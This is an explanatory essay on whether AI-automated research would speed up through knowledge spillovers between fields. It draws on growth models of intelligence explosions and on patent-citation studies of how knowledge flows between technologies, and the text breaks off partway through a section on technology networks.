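# Whether AI-automated research would speed up through spillovers across fields

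## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A knowledge spillover occurs when research in one field makes research in another field more productive. Economists have long studied spillovers because the firm that pays for an invention seldom collects all of the benefit. Interest in them has widened since AI systems began to do research, above all research on AI itself. In March 2026, AI carried out 1% of the research and development work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, with no more than broad oversight from people; by August the share had reached 26%, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

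If the same happens in other fields, progress could speed up in two ways. Each field may move faster because it has more and better researchers, whether human or machine, which is a within-field speed-up. Or advances in one field may speed up others, as when better materials lead to better chips, better chips to more capable AI, and more capable AI to still better materials. The two require different evidence, and a forecaster who doesn't separate them can easily count the same progress twice.

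### A checkable form of the claim

The quantity to estimate is the fraction of the progress added by automating research that would come from spillovers across fields. We can define it by comparing three versions of the next ten years. In the first, nobody automates research and every field keeps its old pace. In the isolated version, AI takes over much of the research in every field, but each field receives from the others only the ideas it would have received without automation. In the connected version, AI does the same work and all the new discoveries pass between fields. If the three versions produce 10, 25 and 30 years' worth of progress at the old pace, automation adds 20 years in the connected version. Fields speeding up alone account for 15 of those years and spillovers for the other 5, so the fraction is a quarter.

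Nobody can run the isolated decade, so the estimate has to come from a model whose parts someone has measured. The thought experiment is still useful because it settles two awkward cases. In the first, AI speeds up biology, chemistry and physics at the same time, which can look like spillovers even if nothing has passed between the fields. They would speed up in the isolated decade too, so this speed-up isn't a spillover. The second case is AI itself. A biologist who hands work to today's AI systems adds research effort to biology, which is a within-field speed-up. If those systems then improve faster than they otherwise would because AI developers have automated their own research, the further gain to biology is a spillover from AI.

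### Three routes between fields

The word "spillover" covers at least three mechanisms, and they behave differently.

A direct spillover is an idea from one field that makes research in another more productive. Suppose crystallographers work out why lithium ions move easily through one family of ceramics. Battery engineers who read the result can drop hundreds of candidate materials without testing them, so their search goes faster for the same effort. The benefit is limited to fields that can use the result, so linguists gain nothing from it.

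A shared-tool spillover passes through a tool that many fields use. Jones and Tonetti (2026) mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* as a specialised model that automates part of the research process. Progress in machine learning produced AlphaFold, and people who study drugs, enzymes or crop diseases can use it to save laboratory time without knowing any machine learning. The total effect grows with the number of fields that use the tool. A loop forms only if some of those fields later produce something that improves the tool.

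Recombination means making a new idea by joining existing ones. Gutenberg's printing press combined the screw press, already used in wine-making, with cast metal type. The invention came from seeing that these two known things fitted together, and it did not make research into wine any more productive. The number of possible pairs grows quickly (1,000 ideas make 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 make almost two million), so judgement about which pairs are worth trying is scarce.

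AI may act through all three of these routes at once. If an AI system reads the crystallographers' paper and proposes the ceramic to the battery engineers, that event is an example of all three, so adding up the estimates for each route would count it three times.

### How research effort becomes progress

Growth economists describe research with an ideas production function. In words, the rate of new discovery equals the amount of research effort times what a unit of effort yields, given what people already know. The standard version goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes as

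Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is its change per unit of time, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their individual productivity. The exponent λ is at most one. When it is below one, doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles what they achieve, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The exponent β represents diminishing returns, or "fishing out", which occur because researchers find the easy ideas first. With β at 0.5, the same team achieves half the percentage growth once the technology has become four times better.

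Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that earlier work found β well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress in them has needed more and more research effort.

To see what feedback does in a single field, keep research effort constant, choose units so that the constants drop out, and write S for the field's knowledge:

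Ṡ = S^(1−β)

The percentage growth rate is then S^(−β). If S starts at 1, then S^β = 1 + βt when β is not zero, and S grows exponentially when β is zero.

| β | Path of S over time t | Time taken by the first, second and third doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | Growth goes on, ever more slowly in percentage terms |
| 0 | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | Steady exponential growth |
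| −0.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 | S reaches infinity at t = 2 |

All three cases contain feedback. Even when β is 0.5, more knowledge leads to larger yearly additions to knowledge, but the additions grow more slowly than the stock. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, illustrates this with a numerical example. 200 units of input produce 20 of output, and a tenth of the output is put back in, so inputs grow by 1%. If 400 units later produce 40, growth is still 1%. If they produce 80 instead, growth rises to 2%, and if 800 units then produce 320, it rises to 4%. If the 400 units produced only 30, growth would fall to 0.75%, even though a tenth of the output was still being put back in.

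Economists call growth "explosive" when the model reaches infinity in finite time, as it does with β at −0.5. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen literally. The model may fit well over a large range of capability and then fail near some limit. He also shows that explosive growth requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. This matters for spillovers because a loop that passes through factories and laboratories usually takes longer than one that stays inside a computer.

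Automation changes the calculation because AI does the research. Ord follows recent models in setting research labour, L, equal to computing power times the efficiency of AI software, A. L then rises with A, and the exponent on A goes from 1−β to 1+λ−β. With constant computing power, progress accelerates if β is below λ, whereas with a constant human workforce it accelerates only if β is below zero. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, growth would fade with a constant number of human researchers but accelerate with fully automated research.

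The ratio λ/β gives the returns to research, r, which is the long-run percentage gain in a technology from one percent more research input. (Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, which exceeds one exactly when λ/β does.) Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, though the data are limited. Forethought cites 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r for AI software is comfortably above one, spillovers only hasten an acceleration that would happen without them, but if it is a little below one, they could determine whether there is an acceleration at all.

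These models also treat λ as a constant, however large the research workforce becomes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible because some steps have to wait for others. For example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. If methods for dividing up research improve too slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once and not keep raising it.

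A faster pace of research is different from a pace that keeps rising. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same METR report that the company appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. This large speed-up within one field has already happened, but it is less clear whether it can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for AI progress to accelerate without an increase in outside inputs.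 They roughly estimated the figure at 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and saw signs that it was increasing.

### Where one field ends and another begins

The split between within-field and cross-field progress depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between fields. Better AI software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more capable AI. The same loop is a spillover from software to chips and back if the two count as separate fields, but a within-field speed-up if both count as "AI".

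Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes a software loop, a chip-technology loop and a chip-production loop, and combines the first two into an "AI-technology" explosion. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration alone, and software and chip technology together about 75%. The difference could be counted as the contribution of spillovers, but not if AI is treated as one field.

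The choice of field boundaries also affects the measured value of β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software (S) and chips (H) each have an own-field β of 0.5, and that the spillover strength, k, is 0.3, meaning that a 1% rise in knowledge in either field raises research productivity in the other by 0.3%. Software's growth rate is then proportional to S^(−0.5) × H^(0.3), which becomes S^(−0.2) if the two advance in step. An analyst who treats them as one field will therefore find a β of 0.2 and no spillovers, and will predict the same path as an analyst who keeps them apart. But a forecaster who takes the 0.2 from the combined data and adds a spillover of 0.3 counts the spillover twice. The exponent becomes +0.1, and the forecast shows an explosion that the original numbers rule out.

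Estimates for AI software may carry some of this risk. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that AI software progress and the computing power available for experiments have both grown three- to fourfold a year. If experiments on ever more chips helped produce the software gains, a β fitted to the software record alone already includes some help from the chip industry. The sensible precaution is to choose the list of fields before measuring anything, keep to it throughout, and then repeat the analysis with a coarser and a finer list. Conclusions about total progress should stay the same, although the split between a field's own research and spillovers from other fields will change.

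### Takeoff speed, and three views of it

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from automating AI research to capabilities far beyond human level. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses milestones to track this progress. An Automated Coder can replace a leading project's whole coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes the project's human researchers obsolete as well. Artificial superintelligence outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin between those humans and the median professional. In some of the group's simulations, the last two milestones are a few months apart. In others, progress peters out and can pick up again only with more computing power. The simulations leave out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, where many spillovers would occur.

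Fast takeoff need not mean fast economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they still consider growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10%.

Chan and colleagues think AI software research could accelerate on its own. They say the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at the cited levels and no other bottleneck appeared. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a similar view, assuming the stock of hardware stays constant.

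Epoch AI thinks acceleration has to involve many sectors. Research requires experiments as well as thought, and if the two substitute for each other as poorly as machines and workers do in American manufacturing, a feedback loop limited to software would peter out before efficiency had risen tenfold.

Jones and Tonetti expect bottlenecks to keep the acceleration slow, because the tasks people still do limit the output of everything else. If past patterns continue with AI, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also expects the large gains only once AI has taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

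To choose among these views, a forecaster can start with patent citations, which record some of the knowledge that passes between fields, and then check whether past flows raised later invention and whether those gains compounded. The next step is to calculate whether flows of that size could overcome diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a network model for this problem. The forecaster can then add AI to the calculation as a tool that many fields share. Recombination needs separate treatment, first with a model of when AI would favour distant combinations of ideas, and then with tests of whether actual systems find useful ones. It makes sense to adjust a forecast of takeoff speed only after all these steps.

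## Measuring knowledge flows between fields with patent citations

An inventor who applies for a patent has to show that the invention is new, so the published patent cites earlier patents that bear on that question. Patent offices also sort every patent into technology classes. Economists use the citations and classes to trace which fields build on which others across millions of inventions. If a battery patent cites a ceramics patent, they take this as a sign that knowledge passed from ceramics to batteries. One citation is weak evidence, so they add up the citations between each pair of fields and arrange the totals in a matrix.

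### Building a citation matrix

Suppose that patents in three fields make the following citations (the numbers are invented).

| Citing field | To chips | To software | To medical devices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 700 | 240 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Software | 180 | 300 | 20 | 500 |
| Medical devices | 50 | 30 | 120 | 200 |

Dividing each row by its total shows where a field gets its knowledge. Medical device patents make 25% of their citations to chip patents, 15% to software patents and 60% to earlier medical device patents. Only 6% of the citations in chip patents go to medical device patents, so chips are upstream of medical devices.

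The analyst has to decide whether to keep the own-field citations on the diagonal. Without them, 62.5% of medical-device citations go to chips and 37.5% to software. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) report results both ways in *Innovation Network*, the most influential study of this kind. They regard a field's own past as usually its most important source of knowledge, so a full account of growth has to include it. But a field's own past is a poor test of whether knowledge flows matter, because whatever made the field grow before, such as rising government funding, may still be making it grow now. This is less of a problem with past invention in other fields.

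The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide technology into fields. If we merge chips and software in the example, the 420 citations between them become own-field citations, and the own-field share rises from 70% for chips and 60% for software to 95% for the merged field. The US patent system offers three levels of division, and Acemoglu and colleagues' figures for the citations a patent receives show how much the choice matters.

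| Definition of a field | Citations from other fields, one year after invention | Citations from other fields, ten years after |
|---|---|---|
| 484 classes | 38% | 49% |
| 36 subcategories | 28% | 37% |
| 6 categories | 19% | 25% |

After one year, 62% of citations come from the same patent class, and after ten years 51% do. Because the share from other classes grows over time, an analyst who counts only citations made soon after invention will underestimate spillovers. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore calculate a separate citation rate for each of the first ten years after invention.

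The table shows that a field's own past is the largest single source of what it cites, even when fields are as narrow as patent classes. It doesn't show that up to half of progress comes from other fields, because citation shares don't measure how much each source contributed. One borrowed idea can matter more than fifty references to close rivals. The table also describes the ordinary flow of knowledge, whereas the fraction defined in the previous section concerns only the extra flow that automation would cause.

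### Using past links to predict later invention

A matrix of citations shows where knowledge seems to have come from, but not whether it helped. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore tested whether a field produces more patents after its upstream fields have had a productive decade.

Suppose the citations in the example refer to 500 chip patents and 600 software patents. Medical devices then make 0.10 citations per chip patent and 0.05 per software patent. Multiplying these rates by the number of upstream patents gives 50 + 30 = 80, an index of how much medical-device patenting to expect. If chip patenting rises by 20% and software patenting stays the same, the index rises to 60 + 30 = 90. Only the percentage change, here 12.5%, matters. The real calculation also accounts for age, so a patent from 1990 contributes to the prediction for 1997 at the rate typical of seven-year-old patents.

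The data covered 1.8 million US patents with application dates from 1975 to 2004 and at least one inventor living in an American metropolitan area. The three economists measured the network from citations in 1975–94 and used it to predict patenting in 1995–2004. Because they fixed the network in advance, links that formed during the test period couldn't help the prediction.

Two patent subcategories, chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology, illustrate how growth in one field can follow growth in the fields it draws on. They had similar patenting rates in 1975–84. Nuclear and X-ray technology took about a quarter of its outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, and coatings depended to a similar extent on miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next ten years, patenting grew much less in electrical measurement than in miscellaneous chemicals. After 1995, patenting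 in coatings grew twice as much as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

Across all 36 subcategories, 10% more expected patenting was associated with 8% more actual patenting, or 9% if the index included own-field citations. Upstream patenting explained 55% of the variation between subcategories. Much of this could reflect size alone, since large fields tend to stay large. A more demanding version removes each subcategory's average and each year's average to test whether a field patents more than usual when its upstream fields have been unusually productive. In this version, 10% more expected patenting was associated with about 8.5% more actual patenting (a coefficient of 0.85, with a standard error of 0.17), and the share of variation explained fell to 14%.

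When Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis for 353 of the finer patent classes, 10% more expected patenting was associated with 3–4% more actual patenting. In the example, the 12.5% increase in the index for medical devices would be associated with about 10% more patents using the subcategory estimate, but 4–5% more using the class estimate. Which estimate a forecaster needs depends on whether the chosen fields are closer in breadth to subcategories or to classes.

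The result for classes also depends on the comparison. In a third test, the three economists totaled each class's patents over 1995–2004 and controlled for its patenting in the previous decade. Each 10% increase in the index was associated with 3.5% more patents. When they compared classes only with others in the same broad category, which removes trends common to all of chemistry or all of electronics, the figure fell to 1.9%. When they predicted growth since the previous decade instead of the level of patenting, it fell to 1.0%. All of these estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the existence of the link is much more certain than its size.

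### Few upstream fields matter

The top 20 upstream classes supply 80% of a typical patent class's citations. This fits neither of two assumptions often made in growth models, that every field draws on one common pool of knowledge or that each field draws only on its own. Predictive power is even more concentrated than citations. A 10% increase in the part of the index due to the ten most important upstream classes was associated with 3.0% more patents. The figure was 0.7% for the next ten classes and slightly negative for all the rest, and neither of these two estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

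Almost half of the citations to the top ten classes cross from one of the six broad categories to another, as when drug patents build on organic chemistry. But when Acemoglu and colleagues grouped upstream classes by the official hierarchy instead of by citations, they found no effect from outside the category. They consider this grouping cruder, because it mixes the few outside classes that matter with hundreds that don't. Most entries in the matrix of a spillover model should therefore be close to zero. A field's spillover strength k, which is defined for a rise in all other fields' knowledge, may come mostly from about ten of them.

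The pattern changes slowly. The entries in the matrix correlated above 0.9 with those of the previous decade and above 0.8 over twenty years. This makes old citation data useful for forecasting the near future. It also means that the method has never been tested on a period when the set of fields that can use each other's work changed suddenly.

Acemoglu and colleagues report that their results hold when any one subcategory is removed but, more worryingly, not when all the computer and communication fields are removed. One explanation is that computing was the main source of spillovers in the 1990s, which would make it a good precedent for AI. Another is that a boom in information technology raised patenting in several linked fields at once. Either way, the evidence for spillovers from other technologies is weaker than a sample of 1.8 million patents suggests.

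### Separating spillovers from common shocks

The boom explanation is an example of a common shock. Suppose consumers suddenly want mobile phones. Firms patent more chips, antennas and batteries, which are fields that already cite each other. Chip patents in one year will then predict battery patents in the next, even if no battery engineer learns anything from a chip designer.

The direction of citations can help distinguish spillovers from common shocks. A common shock should raise patenting both in the fields that a given field cites and in the fields that cite it, whereas a spillover should run only from the cited field to the citing one. Acemoglu and colleagues built a second index from downstream fields and compared it with their first. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, they write that upstream innovation predicts later downstream patenting but that the reverse doesn't hold.

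In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) tried to predict how fast patenting grows in each field. This is harder than predicting the number of patents, which changes little from year to year. Using 9.8 million US patents from 1836 to 2017 in about 650 fields, they found that fields grew faster when the fields they cited were growing faster. The correlation disappeared when they kept the strength of each link but reassigned it to a random field. Using the citation network improved forecasts of patenting by 20% on average over forecasts that treated each field separately, and by 28% if the forecaster already knew how fast the neighbouring fields would grow.

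Improvements of this size are useful for predicting patents, but they don't show that one field's growth caused another's, because linked fields also grow together when they share a boom. A correlation that comes from common shocks wouldn't help a forecaster predict what would happen to other fields if AI sped up research in one of them.

### Liu and Ma's test with tax changes

Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, use changes in taxation to address the problem. They also extend the network worldwide, using over 36 million patents from more than 40 patent authorities, divided into 131 classes. Because firms often patent one invention in several countries, Liu and Ma count only the first filing and assign it all the citations made by the later ones.

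Their test for the United States covers 95 industries. For each industry and year, they build an index of upstream knowledge from the patents of other industries over the previous ten years, weighted by citation shares. They compare this index with the industry's new patents, controlling for its own research spending and for fixed differences between industries and between years. A 1% increase in upstream knowledge is associated with 0.56% more patents. The same index for downstream industries has a small negative coefficient that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

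To isolate changes that owe nothing to a common boom, Liu and Ma use the fact that American states tax research differently and change their rules at different times. The method has several steps:

1. They calculate what research costs in each state and year after tax credits, depreciation allowances and corporate taxes.
2. They average these costs for each industry according to where its inventors work, and add a smaller federal component.
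3. They predict each industry's patents from its research costs.
4. They build the upstream index again from the predicted patents, and use only the variation in actual upstream knowledge that follows this second index.

If Massachusetts uses tax policy to make research cheaper, for example, industries with many inventors there should produce more patents for a reason unrelated to consumer demand. If other industries that cite their patents then produce more too, a spillover is the natural explanation. This method gives an estimate of 0.58, almost the same as before. In international data, using a similar measure of each country's research costs raises the estimate from 0.16 to 0.23. Liu and Ma suggest that differences of language and culture may weaken spillovers between countries.

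These results make it unlikely that shared demand or shared technical opportunities explain the whole pattern. Its size is less certain, since the standard error of 0.27 on the American estimate is consistent with values from about 0.06 to 1.1. Tax credits could also produce part of the pattern without any spillover. If chip designers and software engineers work in the same states, one credit makes research cheaper in both industries at once. Controlling for each industry's own research spending only partly addresses this.

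An industry might also benefit from buying better components rather than from learning new ideas. Liu and Ma tested this by adding an index that weights other industries by how much the industry buys from them. The index's coefficient was 0.26, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the coefficient on upstream knowledge fell only slightly, to 0.51. Industries buy from a rather different set of industries than they learn from. The correlation between the two networks ranges from 0.19 to 0.41 across the ten countries with the most patents.

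When Liu and Ma add each industry's own past patents to the regression, the coefficients are 0.76 for upstream knowledge and 0.64 for the industry's own. The larger upstream coefficient doesn't show that spillovers account for more of the growth, because that also depends on how much each kind of knowledge increased. A forecaster also can't use 0.56 as the spillover strength k. The index adds up ten years of patenting with weights that depend on citation shares, so a 1% rise in the knowledge of every other industry needn't raise the index by 1%.

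### How long the effect takes

Liu and Ma also find that the effect of upstream knowledge on new patents halves in about four years. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) reaches a compatible result with a different method. It uses 6.5 million US patents in 128 sectors and measures how close sectors are by the wording of their patent abstracts. An unexpected rise in innovation in neighbouring sectors led to more innovation within about five years, after which the effect disappeared. When a sector became better connected to others, the benefit took more than five years to appear but lasted longer.

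These lags are long compared with the year or so in which some forecasters expect AI software to transform itself. A loop from software through chips and materials and back to software would include at least three such lags. But the estimates are based on research done by humans, and part of the lag is the time a person takes to hear about a result and understand it. AI could shorten that part without shortening the time an experiment takes.

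### Which fields are central

Some fields pass knowledge to many others, directly or through intermediate fields. Liu and Ma measure this with eigenvector centrality, which scores a field by how much other fields cite it and how central those fields are. To calculate it, we start with equal weights for all fields, then repeatedly pass each field's weight to the fields it cites, in proportion to its citations, until the weights stop changing. In the three-field example, the weights settle at 53% for chips, 36% for software and 11% for medical devices. In Liu and Ma's growth model, dividing research effort according to these weights maximises long-run growth. This result depends on many assumptions and belongs with the calculation of loop strength.

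In their data, the most central class is medical and veterinary science, followed by computing, basic electric elements (which include semiconductors), electric communication, and measuring and testing. Vehicles, optics, chemical and physical processes, polymers and engineering elements complete the top ten. The top class's centrality score is about twice that of the fifth, ten times that of the twentieth and thirty times that of the fiftieth.

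Citations also follow a hierarchy, in which peripheral fields cite central ones heavily but are seldom cited in return. This limits where loops can form, because a loop needs knowledge to return to the field where it started. Faster research on semiconductors can help many fields, but most of them will send little knowledge back. Any strong loop is therefore likely to run among the few central fields, which include computing, semiconductors and communications.

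Medicine's first-place ranking needs some caution because Liu and Ma keep own-field citations in the matrix. If medical devices in the example made 90% of their citations to their own field instead of 60%, their centrality would rise from 11% to 34%, even if chips and software cited them exactly as before. Acemoglu and colleagues leave own-field citations out of their network, and they place drugs at the edge and electrical devices and materials processing nearer the middle. The treatment of own-field citations probably explains part of this difference. Computing and electronics are safer choices of central fields than medicine.

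### What a patent citation records

All of these results rely on the assumption that citations reflect knowledge flows, at least on average. But inventors don't choose most of the citations. *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents* (Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat, 2009) covers every US patent granted in 2001–03, the first years in which the patent office marked the citations that its examiners had added. Examiners added 63% of the citations on the average patent, and all of them on 40% of patents. Their share was higher in electronics, communications and computing, the fields on which the 2016 result depends.

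In *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000) asked inventors about the patents they had cited. About half of the citations corresponded to no communication that the inventors could perceive, and some linked inventions with no visible technical relation. But inventors reported communication significantly more often for the cited patents than for placebo patents included for comparison. Citations are therefore an informative but very noisy measure of knowledge flows.

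Adding up thousands of citations removes much of the random noise, but not any systematic bias. If examiners search mainly within their own speciality, for instance, they will add too many own-field citations, and the matrix will understate spillovers. A possible alternative is to use citations in the main text of patents, where inventors have more influence than on the official front-page list. *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) collected 49.5 million of these. A survey of patent attorneys indicated that an in-text citation is 19–44% more likely to come from the inventor than a front-page citation supplied by the applicant is. Only about a quarter of the in-text citations also appear on the front page.

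The two kinds of citation may lead to different estimates of spillovers. Verluise and colleagues find that in-text citations point to patents that are closer in wording to the citing patent and more often belong to the same firm. A matrix built from them would probably put more weight on earlier patents in the same field and in closely related fields. But Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues find larger effects between sectors when they measure links by the wording of patents rather than by citations. So it isn't clear whether the standard matrix overstates or understates spillovers.

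### Science, software and research tools

Patent citations miss some knowledge flows. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen compared patents with a survey of industrial laboratories and found that citations reflect published knowledge from public research but miss what firms learn privately or through contracts. According to Nelson (2009), earlier studies suggest that patents leave out much innovation and include many inventions of little economic importance.

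Science is the largest omission from a matrix of citations between patents. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) traces 360,419 papers funded by the US National Science Foundation to later patents. Typically, a second paper cites the funded one, a third cites the second, and a patent cites the third. The funded paper appears about eight years before the patent application on average. The matrix contains none of these steps. If physics influenced chips and drugs in this way, the matrix would show both fields advancing, with no connection to physics or to each other.

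Knowledge flowing from technology back to science is even harder to detect. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a mainly historical study, also checks modern engineering articles and finds that 7.3% are cited by a patent, but only 2.0% cite one. Li and Bu (2026), in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, searched 189,073 AI-related papers in a large archive of biomedical research and found marked references to patents in 0.4% of them. Many of these references served only as background. Scientists who use a patented instrument or method usually have no reason to cite the patent, so the low figures don't mean that science learns little from technology.

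The same problem affects shared tools. The front-page list helps an examiner decide whether an invention is new, so it isn't meant to include the equipment the inventor used. A chemist who finds a drug using AlphaFold has to cite similar drugs, but not AlphaFold, even if it saved months of laboratory work. The matrix can therefore record a direct spillover, where a chemical invention builds on a machine-learning invention, but it will mostly miss spillovers through shared tools. This gap is serious because shared tools may be the most important route for spillovers from AI.

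AI patents are difficult to count because they have no official class of their own. The US patent office uses a machine-learning model to label them. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, report that only 40.5% of the patents with this label concern AI, and that the label misses 62.5% of those that do. Such errors can make citations within AI look like spillovers between fields. If these errors were random, 62.5% of the citations between AI patents would seem to enter or leave the field, even before counting errors in the citing patent's label. Their new model misses fewer than 9% of AI patents and finds 876,668 in the United States between 1976 and 2023. Analysts who want to treat AI as a separate field should start from labels of this quality.

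### More patents are not the same as faster progress

Every estimate so far is about the number of patents, while the models in the previous section are about the level of technology. If a field produces 10% more patents but each brings an improvement 5% smaller than before, its progress rises by only 4.5%. Diminishing returns could easily make the improvements smaller in this way.

Liu and Ma partly answer this concern by repeating their analysis with measures of patent quality. Upstream knowledge predicts how many citations an industry's new patents will later receive, with a coefficient of 0.79, and how much the stock market values them, with a coefficient of 0.91, so the extra patents are not just trivial ones. Still, citations and stock prices measure progress imperfectly, since a patent can benefit its owner by keeping competitors out.

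The connection with economic output is weaker still. Reviewing earlier work, Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues note that patents go with higher productivity and market value in individual firms, but that the relation is less clear for whole economies. In their own results, sectors' influence on each other's innovation has increased in recent decades, while the returns to research have fallen. Stronger links between fields may therefore not produce faster growth, since any gains from them over that period didn't stop new ideas from becoming harder to find.

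## Checking whether spillovers have compounded in the past

Evidence from tax changes suggests that research in one field raises invention in the fields that cite it. For the effect to compound, those fields have to help the original field in turn. For example, drug chemists who benefit from better chips might devise a compound that lets chip makers etch finer circuits.

The size of the gain that comes back also matters. If each trip around the loop brings back a tenth of the previous gain, all the later trips together add only 11% to the first gain. If each brings back half, the later trips double it. The total grows without limit only if each trip brings back at least as much as the one before.

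If spillovers have compounded, the historical record should show two things. Knowledge flows between two fields should have raised invention in both, and as links between fields multiplied, growth should have risen by more than the growth of research effort can explain.

### Science and technology in England, 1600–1800

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in 2002 that modern growth began in the eighteenth century, when two kinds of knowledge started to reinforce each other. Propositional knowledge describes how nature works, and prescriptive knowledge describes how to do something, such as build a water wheel. In Mokyr's account, earlier waves of invention died out because neither kind contributed much to the other.

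Water wheels are a good example of theory and engineering improving each other. Theorists' predictions about them were usually wrong, but they gave engineers such as John Smeaton specific questions to test on working models, and the results helped correct the theory of moving water. Improved designs captured 60–80% of the water's energy, up from 30–40% for traditional wheels.

Julius Koschnick, an economist at the University of Southern Denmark, tested whether such cases were typical in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* Writers of the period left few citations to count, so he compared the wording of their works. English titles were then about 55 words long and served as short abstracts. Koschnick used about 286,000 of them, along with short descriptions of patents. A language model converted each text into a list of 768 numbers,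 with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The model was trained on historical texts because some terms have changed meaning, such as "fire engine", which then meant a steam engine.

He calculated two ratios for each work:

- **Innovation** is the work's similarity to its own field's next 20 years, divided by its similarity to the field's past. A high value means that the work was new and that later authors wrote about similar things.
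- **Received spillover** is the work's similarity to the last 20 years of the other kind of knowledge, divided by the same similarity for its closest recent predecessors in its own field.

Suppose a navigation manual of 1765 has a similarity of 0.60 to recent theoretical works, and its closest predecessors have a similarity of 0.50. Its spillover index is the ratio of the two, 1.2. Koschnick tested whether works with a higher spillover index were also more innovative, allowing for differences between subjects and between years. The percentages below are for a doubling of the index.

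| Published | Practical works that drew more on theory | Theoretical works that drew more on practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1640–1719 | Less innovative | No clear difference |
| 1720–39 | Turning point | No clear difference |
| 1740–59 | 8.8% more innovative | 9.5% more innovative |
| 1760–79 | 10.6% more innovative | 8.3% more innovative |

The early negative results are plausible, because bad theory can mislead an inventor. Suction pumps can't raise water more than about ten metres, but followers of Aristotle thought that nature abhorred a vacuum, which implied that a pump could raise water to any height. By 1760–79, patents that drew more on theory were more innovative, by about 9% for a doubling of the index, although there was no significant effect in textiles.

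To validate the measures, Koschnick first applied them to modern patents and scientific articles. A patent with a 1% higher innovation index received 3.7% more citations on average, and patents with a higher spillover index from science were more likely to cite scientific articles. He then checked the historical texts and found that authors who had published both theoretical and practical works had higher spillover indices. But the correlation was only 0.04, so the index is nearly uninformative about any single book and is useful only across thousands of them.

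A change in writing style could also make texts from different fields look more alike. Koschnick therefore repeated the analysis with spillovers from all the other subjects in the catalogue, including poetry, law and travel. For 1760–79, none of these had as large an effect as the spillovers between theory and practice. The positive results for the later years also held when a language model rewrote every title in a plain style.

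This is good evidence that the flows ran in both directions, but weaker evidence that they caused the innovation. Koschnick calls the results associations. Able authors may have both read more widely and written more influential books, even if the reading didn't help. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Practical works by fellows of the Royal Society, England's leading scientific society, had a spillover index 8.7% higher than other practical works. At the rate for 1760–79, that difference is associated with only 1.2% more innovation. We also can't multiply the effects in the two directions to find how much of a gain returned to its source, because doubling a text's resemblance to another field isn't the same as doubling that field's knowledge.

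### Loops among modern technologies

A loop can also pass through many fields. In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) looked for such loops among 121 patent classes between 1980 and 2011. They borrowed the idea of an autocatalytic set from research on the origin of life, where it means a group of molecules that help produce one another. In a network of technologies, it is a group of fields that each receive a link from at least one other field in the group.

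Napolitano and colleagues inferred links between fields from geography instead of citations. They divided 39 countries into more than 3,000 regions, and counted a region as specialised in a field if the field's share of the region's patents exceeded its share of patents worldwide. A link runs from lasers to data storage, for instance, if regions specialised in lasers one year are specialised in data storage the next year more often than chance would predict. To estimate this chance rate, they generated 1,000 random networks for each pair of years. On average, these networks matched the real data in how many fields each region specialised in and how many regions specialised in each field.

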